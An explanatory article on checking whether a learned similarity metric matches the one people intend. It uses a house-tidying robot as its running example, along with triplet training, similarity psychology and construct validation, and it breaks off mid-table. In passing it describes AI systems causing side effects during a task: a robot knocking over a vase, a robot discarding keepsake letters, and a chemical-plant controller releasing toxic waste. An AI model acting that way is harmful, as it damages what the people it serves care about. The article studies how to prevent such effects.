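# How to check that a learned similarity metric is the one people intended, when nobody can write that metric down

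## Why a distance is wanted and why it is learned

A similarity metric is a rule that takes two items and returns a number for how far apart they are. Photo software uses one to find pictures that resemble a given picture, and face recognition uses one to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Engineers often fit these rules to data, sometimes to people's judgments of what resembles what, instead of writing them by hand. When people can tell good answers from bad ones but cannot say what separates them, nobody has a formula to compare the learned rule with. The rule these people want but cannot state is the *intended metric*, and the problem is to find out whether the learned rule matches it.

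Suppose a robot tidies a house while its owners are out. The owners want it to tidy without changing any room "too much". Before acting, the robot predicts how its plan would leave the room, computes a learned distance between the current room and the predicted one, and carries out the plan only if that distance is below a fixed threshold. Straightening the books and cushions should pass this check, but throwing out a box of old letters should not, even though the box is small and the room looks tidier without it.

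### Distances and embeddings

A *distance function* gives every pair of items a number, zero or greater, that is larger the less alike the two items are. Mathematicians keep the word *metric* for a distance function d that also obeys three axioms:

- Identity: d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x and y are the same item.
- Symmetry: d(x, y) = d(y, x).
- The triangle inequality: d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so that a detour never shortens the trip.

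The axioms rule out some measures, such as driving times in a town with one-way streets, which are not symmetric, but they still allow many different metrics. *The Blessing of Distance* (2012), a primer on the subject, includes the maximum metric, which is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps between two points. On a chessboard, this is the number of moves a king needs to get from one square to another. Straight-line distance is also a metric, and using it instead can change which of two squares is nearer to a third.

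To use either one, the robot must represent each version of the room as a point. It does this with an *embedding*, the list of numbers a model uses to represent an item, treated as a point in space. Real embeddings often have a hundred numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the robot's network puts the room as it stands, A, at (0, 0); the room with books and cushions straightened, B, at (3, 3); and the room with only the letters removed, C, at (4, 0).

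| Pair | Straight-line distance | King's distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (cushions straightened) | √18 ≈ 4.24 | 3 |
| A and C (letters gone) | 4 | 4 |
| B and C | √10 ≈ 3.16 | 3 |

Both columns satisfy all three axioms, but losing the letters is the smaller change in the first column and straightening the cushions is the smaller change in the second. The axioms don't determine which column is right, so people have to supply that information.

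A *learned metric* is a distance function fitted to data, usually the distance between two items' embeddings. People use the name even when the function violates the axioms of a metric, which happens often. If the network cannot detect the letters, it maps A and C to the same point and gives them distance zero, though they are different rooms. Many systems also use the square of the straight-line distance, which breaks the triangle inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

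### Training on comparisons

Few people could say whether straightening the cushions is a change of 3 or of 4. Most could answer a *triplet comparison*, which asks whether item A is more like B or more like C. A standard way of training on such triplets comes from face recognition, where Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to turn each photograph of a face into 128 numbers. For each triplet they computed a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

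L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

Here f(x) is the embedding of x, a is the "anchor", p is the item that should be near it, n is the item that should be farther away, and α is a margin. The loss is zero when the squared distance from a to n exceeds the squared distance from a to p by at least α. Otherwise it grows linearly with the shortfall. People call this shape, flat and then rising in a straight line, a hinge.

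A *judge*, meaning a person whose similarity judgments serve as evidence about the intended metric, says that room A is more like room B than like room C. The squared distances from A are 18 to B and 16 to C, so with a margin of 1 the loss is 18 − 16 + 1 = 3. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, which pulls B towards A and pushes C away. If one adjustment leaves A where it is and moves B to (2.7, 2.7) and C to (4.4, 0), the squared distances become 14.58 and 19.36. The sum inside the brackets is then −3.78, so the loss is zero and this triplet causes no further adjustment.

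The adjustment changes what the robot does. Suppose it refuses any action whose straight-line distance is above 4.1. Before the adjustment, it would have refused to straighten the cushions, at 4.24, and thrown out the letters, at 4. Afterwards the distances are 3.82 and 4.4, so it straightens the cushions and refuses to throw out the letters.

The choice of triplets matters a good deal in practice, because those the network already satisfies contribute nothing to training. Schroff and colleagues therefore looked for hard ones. But early in training, the very hardest could make the network collapse and give every face the same embedding. They settled on negatives that were farther from the anchor than the positive was, but by less than the margin (0.2, with every embedding scaled to length 1).

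Their triplets came from knowing who was in each photograph. *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics* (Jain, Mason and Nowak, 2017) studies a case closer to the robot's, in which people judge the comparisons and the distance is "implicitly defined according to human perceptions of similarities and differences". The method leaves the points where they are and learns how much each direction should count, using a table of weights K and the squared distance (x − y)ᵀK(x − y). If K gives the first coordinate full weight and the second a quarter, the squared distance from A is 9 + 2.25 = 11.25 for B and 16 for C, so B is closer, as the judge said. The paper also proves that the number of comparisons needed grows roughly as the number of features times the number of independent directions that matter, so a metric that depends on few directions can be learned from fewer comparisons.

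### Where alignment theorists have wanted a distance

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have often reached a point where a suitable distance function would solve the rest of their problem. The pseudonymous Grue_Slinky (2019) gave up on one such problem, then collected several in the post *Distance Functions are Hard* to warn others against the same approach.

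Counterfactuals are one case where a distance is wanted. "If Lincoln had not been assassinated, he would not have been impeached" seems to be a claim about the closest world to ours in which Lincoln lives. Booth might have missed, the wound might have healed, or someone might have uncovered the plot a day earlier, and nobody has a principled way to say which of these worlds differs least from the real one. A commenter suggested reading the sentence as a claim about leaders resembling Lincoln who served out their terms, but somebody must still decide which leaders resemble him. Another suggested using a model of causes and effects, which may well handle this case, but admitted that mathematics offers no such model. In mathematics, "if 0 = 1" leads straight to nonsense, yet "if the modularity theorem were false" seems to describe a situation one could reason about, even though the theorem,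 a deep result in number theory, has been proved.

Designers of low-impact agents want a distance to measure how much an agent changes the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase because the vase is in its way and its reward covers only the task. A designer can add a penalty for knocking over vases, but can hardly add one for everything that resembles a vase in the relevant respect. The designer could instead penalise change itself, using the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state of the world and the initial one. The paper calls this very naive, because the robot would then resist changes that had nothing to do with it, including those made by other people. It is better to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had stood still, although standing still is a poor baseline for a robot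 that is carrying a heavy box.

None of this addresses the distance, d. A spinning fan can be a constant feature of a room or a source of endless change, depending on how the room is represented. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggested describing the universe by a huge number of "disparate but well-chosen variables" and counting an action as low-impact if it barely shifts them, but this leaves open who should choose the variables. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, put most of the proposals into one formula: the reward that the designer specified, minus λ · d(s, b), where b is the baseline state and λ sets how strongly deviation from it is penalised. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes work on side effects in much the same terms. For agents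 built on language models, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have instead mainly tested for side effects at evaluation time, for instance by letting the agent use simulated tools.

The definition of an adversarial example requires a distance. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs made by applying a small, deliberately worst-case perturbation to an ordinary example, so that the model answers wrongly and with high confidence. In the standard illustration, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too faint to see. The model gets the original x right and the altered x̃ wrong, and ‖x − x̃‖ is small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that for most randomly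 initialised convolutional networks, under mild conditions, one step of gradient descent finds such an x̃ at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528, so 1/√d is about a quarter of one per cent.

This distance is explicit, but it is a stand-in for the one people mean. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel changes most of its pixel values, though nobody would call it a different picture.

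The stand-in can also fail in the other direction. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed perturbed images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, and found that perturbations designed against ten networks also swayed people's choices. The paper includes a picture of a cat that, after a modest perturbation, looks like a dog however long one stares at it. It is then unclear whether a model that answers "dog" has made a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues conceded that the true class of such an image is philosophically hard to define, and assumed that their small perturbations left it unchanged. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) found no consistent definition of adversarial examples in the literature and treated small perturbations as one restricted case. But anyone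 who wants to *prove* that a network has no adversarial examples near a given image must first write down what "near" means, and Grue_Slinky doubted that anyone could do this in a philosophically satisfying way.

The remaining case is similarity between algorithms. Under functional decision theory, a proposal about how rational agents should choose, an agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function that other agents may also be computing. Two such agents can then cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do. An agent should presumably cooperate with an exact copy of itself, and probably with a near-copy, but it is unclear how near the copy must be, and *Logical Correlation* reports no established way of estimating how similar two algorithms are.

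In *Algorithmic Similarity*, LukasM (2019) wrote that a theory of algorithmic similarity should treat an algorithm as the same after a variable is renamed, but should treat the sieve of Eratosthenes and the AKS test as different, even though both identify prime numbers. LukasM also gave a reason to fear that no theory will do this. With enough freedom in grouping the physical states of a bucket of water, one can read almost any computation into the bucket, including a human brain's.

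### An attempt by small edits

Grue_Slinky had spent a couple of hours on this last problem in 2018, in a group of four or five people. They worked with proofs instead of programs, relying on a known correspondence between the two, and hoped to sort proofs into classes that use the same ideas. They reasoned that if an edit to a proof A is tiny compared with A's length and leaves a valid proof, the result should be more or less the same proof. A's class would then contain every proof that a chain of such edits can reach.

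Suppose proof A has 1,000 lines, and an edit may change up to ten. Suppose also that B is a one-line proof of the same theorem, wholly unlike A. Appending B to A is a one-line edit, and the result is valid. Further edits can then delete A ten lines at a time, from its last line backwards, so that no remaining line depends on a deleted one. The text stays a valid proof throughout because it ends with B. After 101 edits only B is left, and the method has put A and B in the same class.

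The chain depends on two separate faults. The first is that "nearly the same" does not carry over from step to step, because a hundred small differences can add up to a large one, as the triangle inequality allows. Sorting proofs into classes discards that total. Using the number of edited lines as a distance would keep it, and would put A and B about a thousand lines apart. But the second fault would remain, which is that the size of an edit to the text is a poor measure of the change in ideas. Renaming a variable throughout A might change every line without changing any idea, while appending B changes one line and adds a complete second proof.

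Doubrovinski (2025), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, dealt with the same trick in programs. In a hypothetical language, each program has two halves and starts with a 1 or a 2 to select which half runs. You can turn one program into a quite different one that computes the same function by typing the new one into the idle half letter by letter, changing the 1 to a 2, and deleting the old half. Doubrovinski allows a step only if it follows a rewriting rule that preserves what *every* program computes. This excludes changing the 1 to a 2, which would alter what a program computes if its halves do different things. The distance between two programs is then roughly the complexity of the most complex rule required by the simplest chain between them, where a rule's complexity is the length of its shortest description.

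Doubrovinski proved that this distance obeys the metric axioms and has no upper bound. If it had one, finitely many rules would suffice, and applying them in every order would list all the programs that compute a given function, which no procedure can do. So some pairs of programs are arbitrarily far apart. These may not be the pairs that people would call different, and it would be hard to find out, since no algorithm can compute this kind of complexity in general. The remedy is also hard to carry back to proofs, because a computer can check whether a text proves a given theorem. A simple rule can therefore delete everything before the last part of a text whenever that part is already a complete proof. This rule always leaves a valid proof, so proof A can again be turned into proof B using only simple rules.

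### Value-laden, or only hard to write down?

Grue_Slinky also looked through the 700-plus pages of the *Encyclopedia of Distances* for a distance that had ever cleared up a fuzzy philosophical question, and found none. This is thin evidence, as Grue_Slinky more or less admits. Grue_Slinky concludes, with medium confidence, that anyone who has reduced a philosophical problem to finding the right distance function should suspect a step in the wrong direction. The distance they want is probably "inherently value-laden", in which case finding it is as hard as the general problem of giving an AI system human values.

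Lindner and colleagues offer a better argument for the same view. In their example, an AI system runs a chemical plant, and its designers penalise it for the mass of waste it releases. Several reactions are available, some with harmless by-products and some with toxic ones. The system picks a reaction that yields a lot of product and little waste, but that waste may be mostly toxic. Raising the penalty does not help, because if it is high enough the system shuts the plant. The distance has to reflect which changes are bad, and mass does not. Some later measures count a change as large if it reduces the agent's ability to reach a range of goals, but then somebody has to choose and weight the goals. Losing the letters is likewise a big change only because of what they mean to their owners.

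A commenter on the post was not convinced. Agents with almost any set of goals, the commenter argued, could agree to think in terms of one common metric and lose next to nothing by it, whereas they could never agree on a common goal. Another replied that "almost any" already assumes some weighting of the possible goals, and that such a weighting is itself a matter of values. The first point may hold for a metric that only helps an agent to think. The robot's metric vetoes plans, so an error in it costs the owners something directly. (Whether a single right metric exists at all is a further question.)

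The commenter who did most to shift the discussion pointed out that successful face recognition systems had been trained using distances between faces. To this commenter, the post's examples showed less that distance functions are hard than that "hardcoding is brittle". Grue_Slinky partly agreed, replying that learning is a practical solution for some distances and that the claim should have been about "fully-specified" ones. Another commenter, who otherwise sided with the post, said that machine learning researchers consider good distances scarce and difficult to learn. Amodei and colleagues had already proposed learning the robot's kind of distance, by training a penalty for side effects across many tasks, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over the furniture.

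The commenters were right that nobody has to write the distance down. But a learned distance is easier to check for faces than for rooms, because whether two photographs show the same person is a fact, and Schroff and colleagues had those facts on record. They could pick a threshold, count how many pairs of different people fell under it, and report an accuracy of 99.63% on a standard test set. There is no such record for rooms. The owners can compare two states of the living room and say whether the change was fine, but they can't state the rule behind their answers, and they can't read the network's rule from its numerical weights. If the robot computes a distance of 3.82, finds it under the threshold and gets to work, they still need a way to check that it learned the right distance.

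## Deciding what the metric has to get right

The robot's owners cannot state the rule they want the metric to follow, but they can say what they want the metric for. They need to do this before anyone collects judgments, because the purpose determines which judgments count as evidence about the metric. If they just ask friends which of two altered versions of the living room is more like the original, one friend may compare the furniture, another may compare how tidy the rooms look, and a third may notice that the letters have gone. A metric could match most of these answers and still be wrong for the robot.

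### Alike in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that "A is similar to B" means very little until someone adds in what respect. Similarity needs a frame of reference, as motion does. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) give an example in *Respects for Similarity*, their review of the psychology of similarity. If Mary says that John is similar to Bill, her listener may have no idea what she means until she adds that both are keen chess players.

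Suppose two things are similar to the extent that they share properties. Any two things share an unlimited number of properties and differ in an unlimited number of others. The living room without the letters has the same walls as before and is the same distance from the moon, but it also lacks several hundred sheets of paper, and each missing sheet could count as a separate difference. Counting properties therefore can't measure similarity until someone chooses which properties to count, and the result depends on that choice.

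Psychologists replied that similarity seems to work anyway. People agree fairly well when they rate it, and maps built from their ratings help to predict how they will sort the same items into categories. Critics answer that experimenters and participants tend to notice the same properties, so the agreement may only reflect shared habits of attention. Medin and colleagues also cite an experiment that casts doubt on there being one correct formula. With the same stimuli, changing the instructions could change whether people's judgments best fitted straight-line distance or city-block distance, which is the sum of the horizontal and vertical gaps.

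Medin and colleagues conclude that the respects in which people compare things vary, but in orderly ways. People judge a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike if someone has first mentioned pets. A five-year-old typically explains "a cloud is like a sponge" by saying that both are round and fluffy, and an adult by saying that both hold water and give it back. Novices sort physics problems by their surface features, while experts sort them by the principles needed to solve them. Whoever runs a validation can therefore influence the respect by choosing the judges and wording the question. If the question is vague, each judge will supply a respect. The context of the judgments can also affect a system trained on them. In *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026) collected judgments of medical images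 and household items in deliberately different contexts, then trained vision models on them. The models' performance differed widely from one context to another.

### Human judgments and the metric axioms

Distances between embeddings are symmetric, and straight-line distances also obey the triangle inequality. If people's similarity judgments have neither property, a learned metric of this kind cannot match all of them, however much data it is trained on.

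The classic evidence comes from Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*. Of 69 students, 66 preferred to say "North Korea is similar to Red China" and only 3 preferred the reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, each group seeing the pairs in the opposite order, and the average rating was higher when the less prominent country came first. Tversky explained this with the *contrast model*, which treats each item as a set of features:

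s(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

Here A and B are the features of a and b, f measures how much a set of features stands out, and θ, α and β are weights. People focus on the item they are asked about, a, so α is larger than β. Suppose f is 5 for the features the two countries share, 2 for those only North Korea has, and 6 for those only China has, and that θ, α and β are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Then the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 1 − 1.5 = 2.5, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 3 − 0.5 = 1.5.

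Later work found the asymmetry in ratings to be fragile. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) had 84 students rate animals and countries on a nine-point scale, and the order made almost no difference (5.48 against 5.39 for the countries), even for five pairs that Tversky had used. They saw asymmetric ratings only when the same people rated both directions. Tversky had also found an asymmetry in a task without ratings, in which people saw two letters for about a millisecond each and mistook the simpler for the more complex more often than the reverse (17.1% against 12.4%). So asymmetry is probably real, but it shouldn't be expected in every set of judgments. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) tested eight language models on Tversky's country pairs and reports asymmetric ratings from all eight when each prompt contained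 one order, but little asymmetry when a prompt contained both. Anyone who uses a language model in place of human judges should therefore ask in both orders.

Tversky's best-known result about context has fared worse. He asked one group whether Sweden, Hungary or Poland was most similar to Austria, and 49% chose Sweden, 36% Hungary and 15% Poland. A second group had Norway as an option instead of Poland, and 14% chose Sweden, 60% Hungary and 26% Norway. Tversky thought the new option changed how people grouped the countries, and so which features mattered. But Norway may have just taken votes from Sweden. The two Nordic countries together got 40%, only nine points below Sweden's share when it was the only Nordic option. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated Tversky's experiments with larger groups and found an average effect of 4.75%. When they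 had people rank all the options, which stops similar options from splitting the vote, they found no sign of an effect.

Some effects of context are a problem for any distance function, whether or not it obeys the metric axioms. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, found reliable cases in which people judged a target to be more like A than B, more like B than C, and more like C than A. A distance function gives each pair one number, so if the target is closer to A than to B, and closer to B than to C, it must also be closer to A than to C. Any such function therefore gets at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

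The triangle inequality is harder to test. In Tversky's example, based on William James, Jamaica is like Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba is like Russia because they were political allies, but Jamaica is not at all like Russia. If the distances are 1, 1 and 5, the inequality fails. Adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfies the inequality without changing the order of the distances, so the order of people's judgments alone can never refute it. *Good Recognition is Non-Metric* (Scheirer, Wilber and colleagues, 2013) describes how Tversky and Itamar Gati tested the inequality by assuming that distances along a line add up. Under that assumption, people's judgments violated it.

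Both kinds of violation appear when people compare relations. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) recounts an experiment in which people judged nurse and patient to be related like mother and baby, and mother and baby like frog and tadpole, but did not judge nurse and patient to be related like frog and tadpole. The first similarity is based on caring and the second on parenthood. The basis for comparison can also change with the order in which the pairs are presented. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) gives the example of "angry : smile" followed by "exhausted : run", which suggests that an angry person does not want to smile and an exhausted person does not want to run. In the opposite order, a reader may first think that running makes people exhausted, and then find no match because smiling does not make people angry.

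How large are the violations in an ordinary set of judgments? Mason, Tripathy and Nowak (2019), in *Learning Nearest Neighbor Graphs from Noisy Distance Samples*, worked with 85 pictures of shoes and a large set of crowdsourced triplet comparisons. They derived a distance for each pair of shoes from how often people matched those two in preference to a third. The triangle inequality did not always hold, but a weaker version did:

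d(i, j) ≤ 1.47 · (d(i, k) + d(k, j))

Fewer than 1% of the distances broke the ordinary inequality, so Mason and colleagues ignored the violations in their evaluation. This seems reasonable for shoes, but the factor of 1.47 could matter for the robot. Suppose the robot takes two actions, each changing the room by a distance of 2. Under the ordinary inequality, the room ends up at most 4 from where it began, which is below the robot's threshold of 4.1. Under the weaker inequality, it could be 5.88 away. With three such actions, even the ordinary inequality allows a total of 6. The robot should therefore compare each predicted room with the room as the owners left it, not with the result of its last action.

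Scheirer and colleagues went further and argued that good recognition systems need not obey the axioms at all. Among 20 published results on a standard face-matching test, the best strict metric scored 85.65% and the best method of any kind scored 93.30%. But the strict metrics all dated from 2008 to 2010, and the best result dated from 2012. Schroff and colleagues later beat all of these results on the same test by putting a threshold on squared straight-line distance, which accepts exactly the same pairs as a suitable threshold on straight-line distance. Breaking the axioms does not seem to be an advantage in itself.

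For the robot, the axiom most worth questioning is symmetry. Throwing out the letters is a large change, but the owners would welcome having them fetched back from the bin. A distance between two embeddings is the same in both directions, so a robot that won't discard the letters also won't retrieve them. If the owners want the two actions treated differently, they have to say so before engineers choose the form of the metric. They can also check their own answers for this difference. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) gives a way to test, from comparisons alone and without assuming a particular model of human error, whether judgments are compatible with a symmetric distance.

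### Naming the respect

The owners should write down in what respect two states of the room should count as similar. If nobody tells the judges, they will probably assume it is "how different the room looks", which makes a new tablecloth a bigger change than the loss of the letters. The owners' concern is closer to "how much we would mind this change if we knew about it".

Researchers have begun to build metrics that take as input the respect in which to compare two images. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, trained a model that receives two images and a phrase such as "pose" or "background" and returns their similarity in that respect. They asked people which image in a set of three was the odd one out in each of several named respects, and collected about a million votes on roughly 24,000 sets. Two annotators picked at random gave the same answer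 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. DreamSim, an earlier metric that returns a single overall similarity, matched a random annotator 50.5% of the time, and the best general-purpose model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 58.4% of the time. The new metric came within 2.8 points of the agreement between annotators.

Much of the disagreement between people and older metrics may therefore come from leaving the respect unstated. But a metric may not keep to the respect even when it is named. When Wang and colleagues asked for similarity in the number of objects, a picture of two ducks scored as more similar to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of anything else. Likewise, a robot told to measure how much its owners would mind a change could still respond partly to how the room looks. Language and vision models proposed the respects in this dataset before people voted, and Wang and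 colleagues dropped a respect whenever three of the five annotators answered "can't tell". That is sensible for a benchmark, but the robot's owners can't drop the changes that people find hard to judge, because the robot will encounter them anyway.

### Domain, judges and use

The *domain of use* is the set of items and decisions to which the metric will be applied. For the robot it might be "changes that this robot can make to the four ground-floor rooms, by day or by lamplight, with its current arms and camera". Good results outside this domain are weak evidence that the metric will work within it. When Wang and colleagues tested their metric on 17 image-processing algorithms whose output was not in its training data, the gap to human agreement grew from 2.8 points to 10.0, although the metric still did better than the alternatives. If the owners later let the robot into the attic, the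 domain changes and the old results no longer cover it.

The owners must also decide whose judgments count. Visitors can say which of two rooms looks tidier, but they don't know what is in the box. In *CLPIPS*, Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) tried to fit an image metric to the people who use it. Each of 20 participants repeatedly rewrote a text prompt to make an image generator reproduce a target picture, then ranked the ten results by similarity to the target. Trinh and colleagues kept the visual features of an existing metric, LPIPS, and retrained only the weights that combine them. The metric's rank correlation with the participants' orderings rose from 0.432 to 0.524, on a scale where identical orderings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

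They call the result personalised, but they fitted one model to all 20 people, and they acknowledge that a single model can only capture the average of its users' preferences. In a household, an average can be a bad compromise. Suppose one owner wrote the letters and would put their loss at 7, while the other would put it at 1. The average is 4, just under the threshold of 4.1, so the robot throws the letters away. If it used the larger of the two numbers, it would keep them. Taking the larger of two metrics also always gives a valid metric. This rule makes the robot more cautious, since either owner can block a change. The owners have to decide whether they want that, because collecting more data won't settle it.

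Judgments also depend on how long people take over them. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment in which shared structure influenced people's comparisons of two figures more when the figures appeared together than when one appeared a second before the other. Elsayed and colleagues' perturbed images swayed people who saw them only briefly. A quick judgment is the right evidence for some purposes, such as checking whether a compressed photograph looks the same as the original. The robot's owners need a considered judgment, because at a glance they might not notice that the box has gone. They should know what each change involved before they judge it, and perhaps judge it again a week later to see whether they still mind.

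The remaining choice is what the robot will do with the number. If it only picks the gentlest of several plans, the metric only has to put the plans in the right order, which is all that Trinh and colleagues tested. If it weighs change against tidiness, as in Lindner and colleagues' formula of reward minus λ · d, the sizes of the distances matter as well. Adjusting λ can correct for the choice of unit, but not for a scale on which some changes count double for no reason. The robot in the example instead vetoes plans, so a threshold of 4.1 has to separate the changes that the owners accept from those they don't, and comparisons alone cannot show where that threshold lies.

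### Does choosing a distance mean settling values?

Several of these choices seem to depend on what the owners care about, which recalls Grue_Slinky's suspicion that such distances are value-laden, and therefore as hard to specify as human values. One commenter on the post argued that nobody has to pick the best distance overall, because different tasks call for different ones, just as a traveller sometimes wants the distance by air and sometimes the travel time. The commenter who thought that agents with almost any goals could share a metric added that each agent could correct for any bias the metric introduced.

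The robot gives a way to test the idea of sharing. Take two households. The first accepts straightened cushions but not the loss of the letters. In the second, a resident with poor sight relies on everything staying where it is, and the letters are junk. Using the earlier labels, where A is the original room, B the room with straightened cushions and C the room without the letters, the two households need

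- d(A, B) ≤ t₁ < d(A, C)
- d(A, C) ≤ t₂ < d(A, B)

where t₁ and t₂ are their thresholds. The first line requires A to be closer to B than to C, and the second requires the opposite. No distance function can do both, even if each household sets its own threshold. The commenter's agents escape this problem because they can correct a shared metric by further reasoning. A robot that acts on the metric's answer has no later step at which to correct it. The two households could still share a *description* of the change, such as a list of what moved, what broke and what left the house, but they would have to weigh the items on that list differently.

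So a metric with a veto does depend on values, but choosing one need not be as hard as solving the whole problem of value alignment. The difficulty depends on where the metric is used. The owners have to judge only the changes that one robot can make to a few rooms, and they can do that without settling their views on taxation or animal rights. A penalty on change to the whole world, of the kind that Amodei and colleagues discussed, would need a judgment about nearly everything, and there Grue_Slinky's warning seems about right. The traveller's example makes the problem look easier than it is, because a clock can measure travel time, whereas "too much change" has meaning only in terms of what somebody cares about.

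Two participants in an online discussion of impact measures, which measure how much an agent changes the world, disagreed about whether a system could learn the necessary structure without asking anyone. One wanted such measures to use as little knowledge of human concepts as possible, but doubted that they could do without it altogether. This participant suggested that agents might learn some of that knowledge by observing how people have arranged the world, and then give extra weight to states in which, say, the cats are still alive. The other replied that somebody must still connect what the agent has learned to its reward. A designer might define bad impact as the owner pressing a "do not like" button. Although each press looks like a single bit of information, it draws on everything the owner knows and cares about, so the definition still relies indirectly on human input.

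Both points hold for the robot. By watching many houses, it could learn without any labels that people keep vases upright and papers in boxes. It could also observe that the box of letters has stood in the same place for twenty years, which is some evidence that somebody wants it there. But the dust behind the bookcase has been there just as long. Things can stay in place because the owners care about them or because the owners neglect them, and the robot needs an answer from the owners to know which.

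### Checking a measure without a gold standard

Psychologists have faced a similar problem since they began to build tests of anxiety or intelligence. Nobody can compare a score on an anxiety test with the true amount of anxiety, because there is no independent record of it. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described a method they called *construct validation*. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that people cannot observe directly and must infer from behaviour. The researcher writes down what the construct should be related to, derives predictions about the test scores, and checks them. For instance, scores on an anxiety test should rise before an examination and fall after successful treatment. No single correct prediction can establish that the test measures anxiety, but if many different predictions hold, it becomes hard to explain the scores as a measure of something else.

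In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that researchers should measure the same attribute by different methods, and different attributes by the same method. This is because two questionnaires may agree partly due to their shared format, for instance when some people tick high numbers on everything. Measures of the same attribute should agree (*convergent validity*), and they should agree more closely than measures of different attributes do (*discriminant validity*). For similarity, Medin and colleagues recommend combining direct judgments with indirect signs such as how often people confuse two items, though they warn that these measures do not fully converge.

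Here is how this might look for the robot. The attribute that the metric should capture is how much the owners mind a change. A different attribute, which could easily pass for it, is how visible the change is. Suppose the owners measure each in two ways, and the robot's distances correlate with the results as follows:

| Attribute | Method | Correlation with the robot's distance |
|---|---|---|
| How much they mind | Comparing pairs of changes | 0.70 |
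| How much they mind | Which changes they undo | 0.55 |
| How visible it is | Comparing pairs of changes | 0.80 |
| How visible it is | How quickly they spot it | 0.65 |

Together, the four rows suggest that the metric measures how visible a change is, though the first two alone would look like a success. The metric agrees with the owners because most of the changes they mind in these rooms are also easy to see. The letters are an exception, and the robot would probably get them wrong.

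With the choices of respect, domain, judges and use in writing, the owners can derive a list of predictions that the right metric should satisfy:

1. Straightening the cushions gets a smaller distance than throwing out the letters.
2. A change in the daylight or in the position of the camera gets a distance close to zero. (In a video of a teacup that Wang and colleagues made, camera angle and sunshine dominated the "overall" similarity between frames.)
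3. Throwing out an envelope of old letters gets a larger distance than throwing out an identical envelope of advertising.
4. Throwing out the letters gets a larger distance than fetching them back from the bin.
5. Throwing out two keepsakes gets at least as large a distance as throwing out either one.
6. The distances match the owners' ordering of changes more closely than they match a visitor's.
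7. The distances are better at predicting which changes the owners undo than which changes they spot quickly.
8. Everyday tidying falls below the threshold, and every change that the owners have ruled out falls above it.

Some of these can be checked without an experiment. Any metric that measures the distance between two embeddings fails the fourth, because it is symmetric, so the owners must either change its design or accept a robot that never retrieves anything from the bin. The third is harder to meet than it looks, because a camera may be unable to tell the two envelopes apart.

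Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that a failed prediction has three possible explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. If the third prediction fails, the metric may not reflect what the letters mean, the owners may care about them less than they said, or the photographs may have been too blurred to show the handwriting. The last two explanations are tempting because they leave the metric unchanged. Evers and Lakens registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, and the owners can do the same with their list. If they later replace a prediction they think was mistaken, they should test the new one on rooms they did not use to make that decision.

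## Measuring agreement with human judgments

Most predictions on the owners' list say that one change should get a larger distance than another. To test many such predictions at once, researchers ask people and the metric the same questions and count how often the answers match. The usual procedure is:

1. Choose items at random from the domain of use. The robot's owners should sample changes that the robot has proposed, because the ones they think of themselves will be unusually memorable.
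2. Ask judges to compare the items in the respect that the owners have written down. Put some of the questions to several judges, or to the same judge twice.
3. Keep part of the judgments out of training.
4. Compute the *agreement score*, which is the share of these held-out comparisons that the learned metric answers as people did.
5. Compare it with the *noise ceiling*, the highest agreement score any metric could reach, given that judges disagree with each other and with themselves.

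If the robot's metric matches human judgments on 410 of 500 held-out comparisons, its agreement score is 82%. That score is poor if a perfect metric could reach 99%, but excellent if a perfect metric could reach only 83%.

Keeping judgments out of training takes care because the same item can occur in many comparisons. If a photograph of the letters appears in 40 training triplets and 10 test triplets, the network may have memorised where that photograph belongs. Dondera, in *Towards Learning Image Similarity from General Triplet Labels*, therefore divided the items instead of the triplets. In one version, 80% of the object categories went to training and validation and 20% to testing, and a triplet counted only if all three of its categories were on the same side. If triplets are drawn at random, this split on average discards about 48% of them for straddling the division and leaves only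 0.2³ = 0.8% for testing.

### What to ask the judges

| Format | What the judge does | What one answer gives |
|---|---|---|
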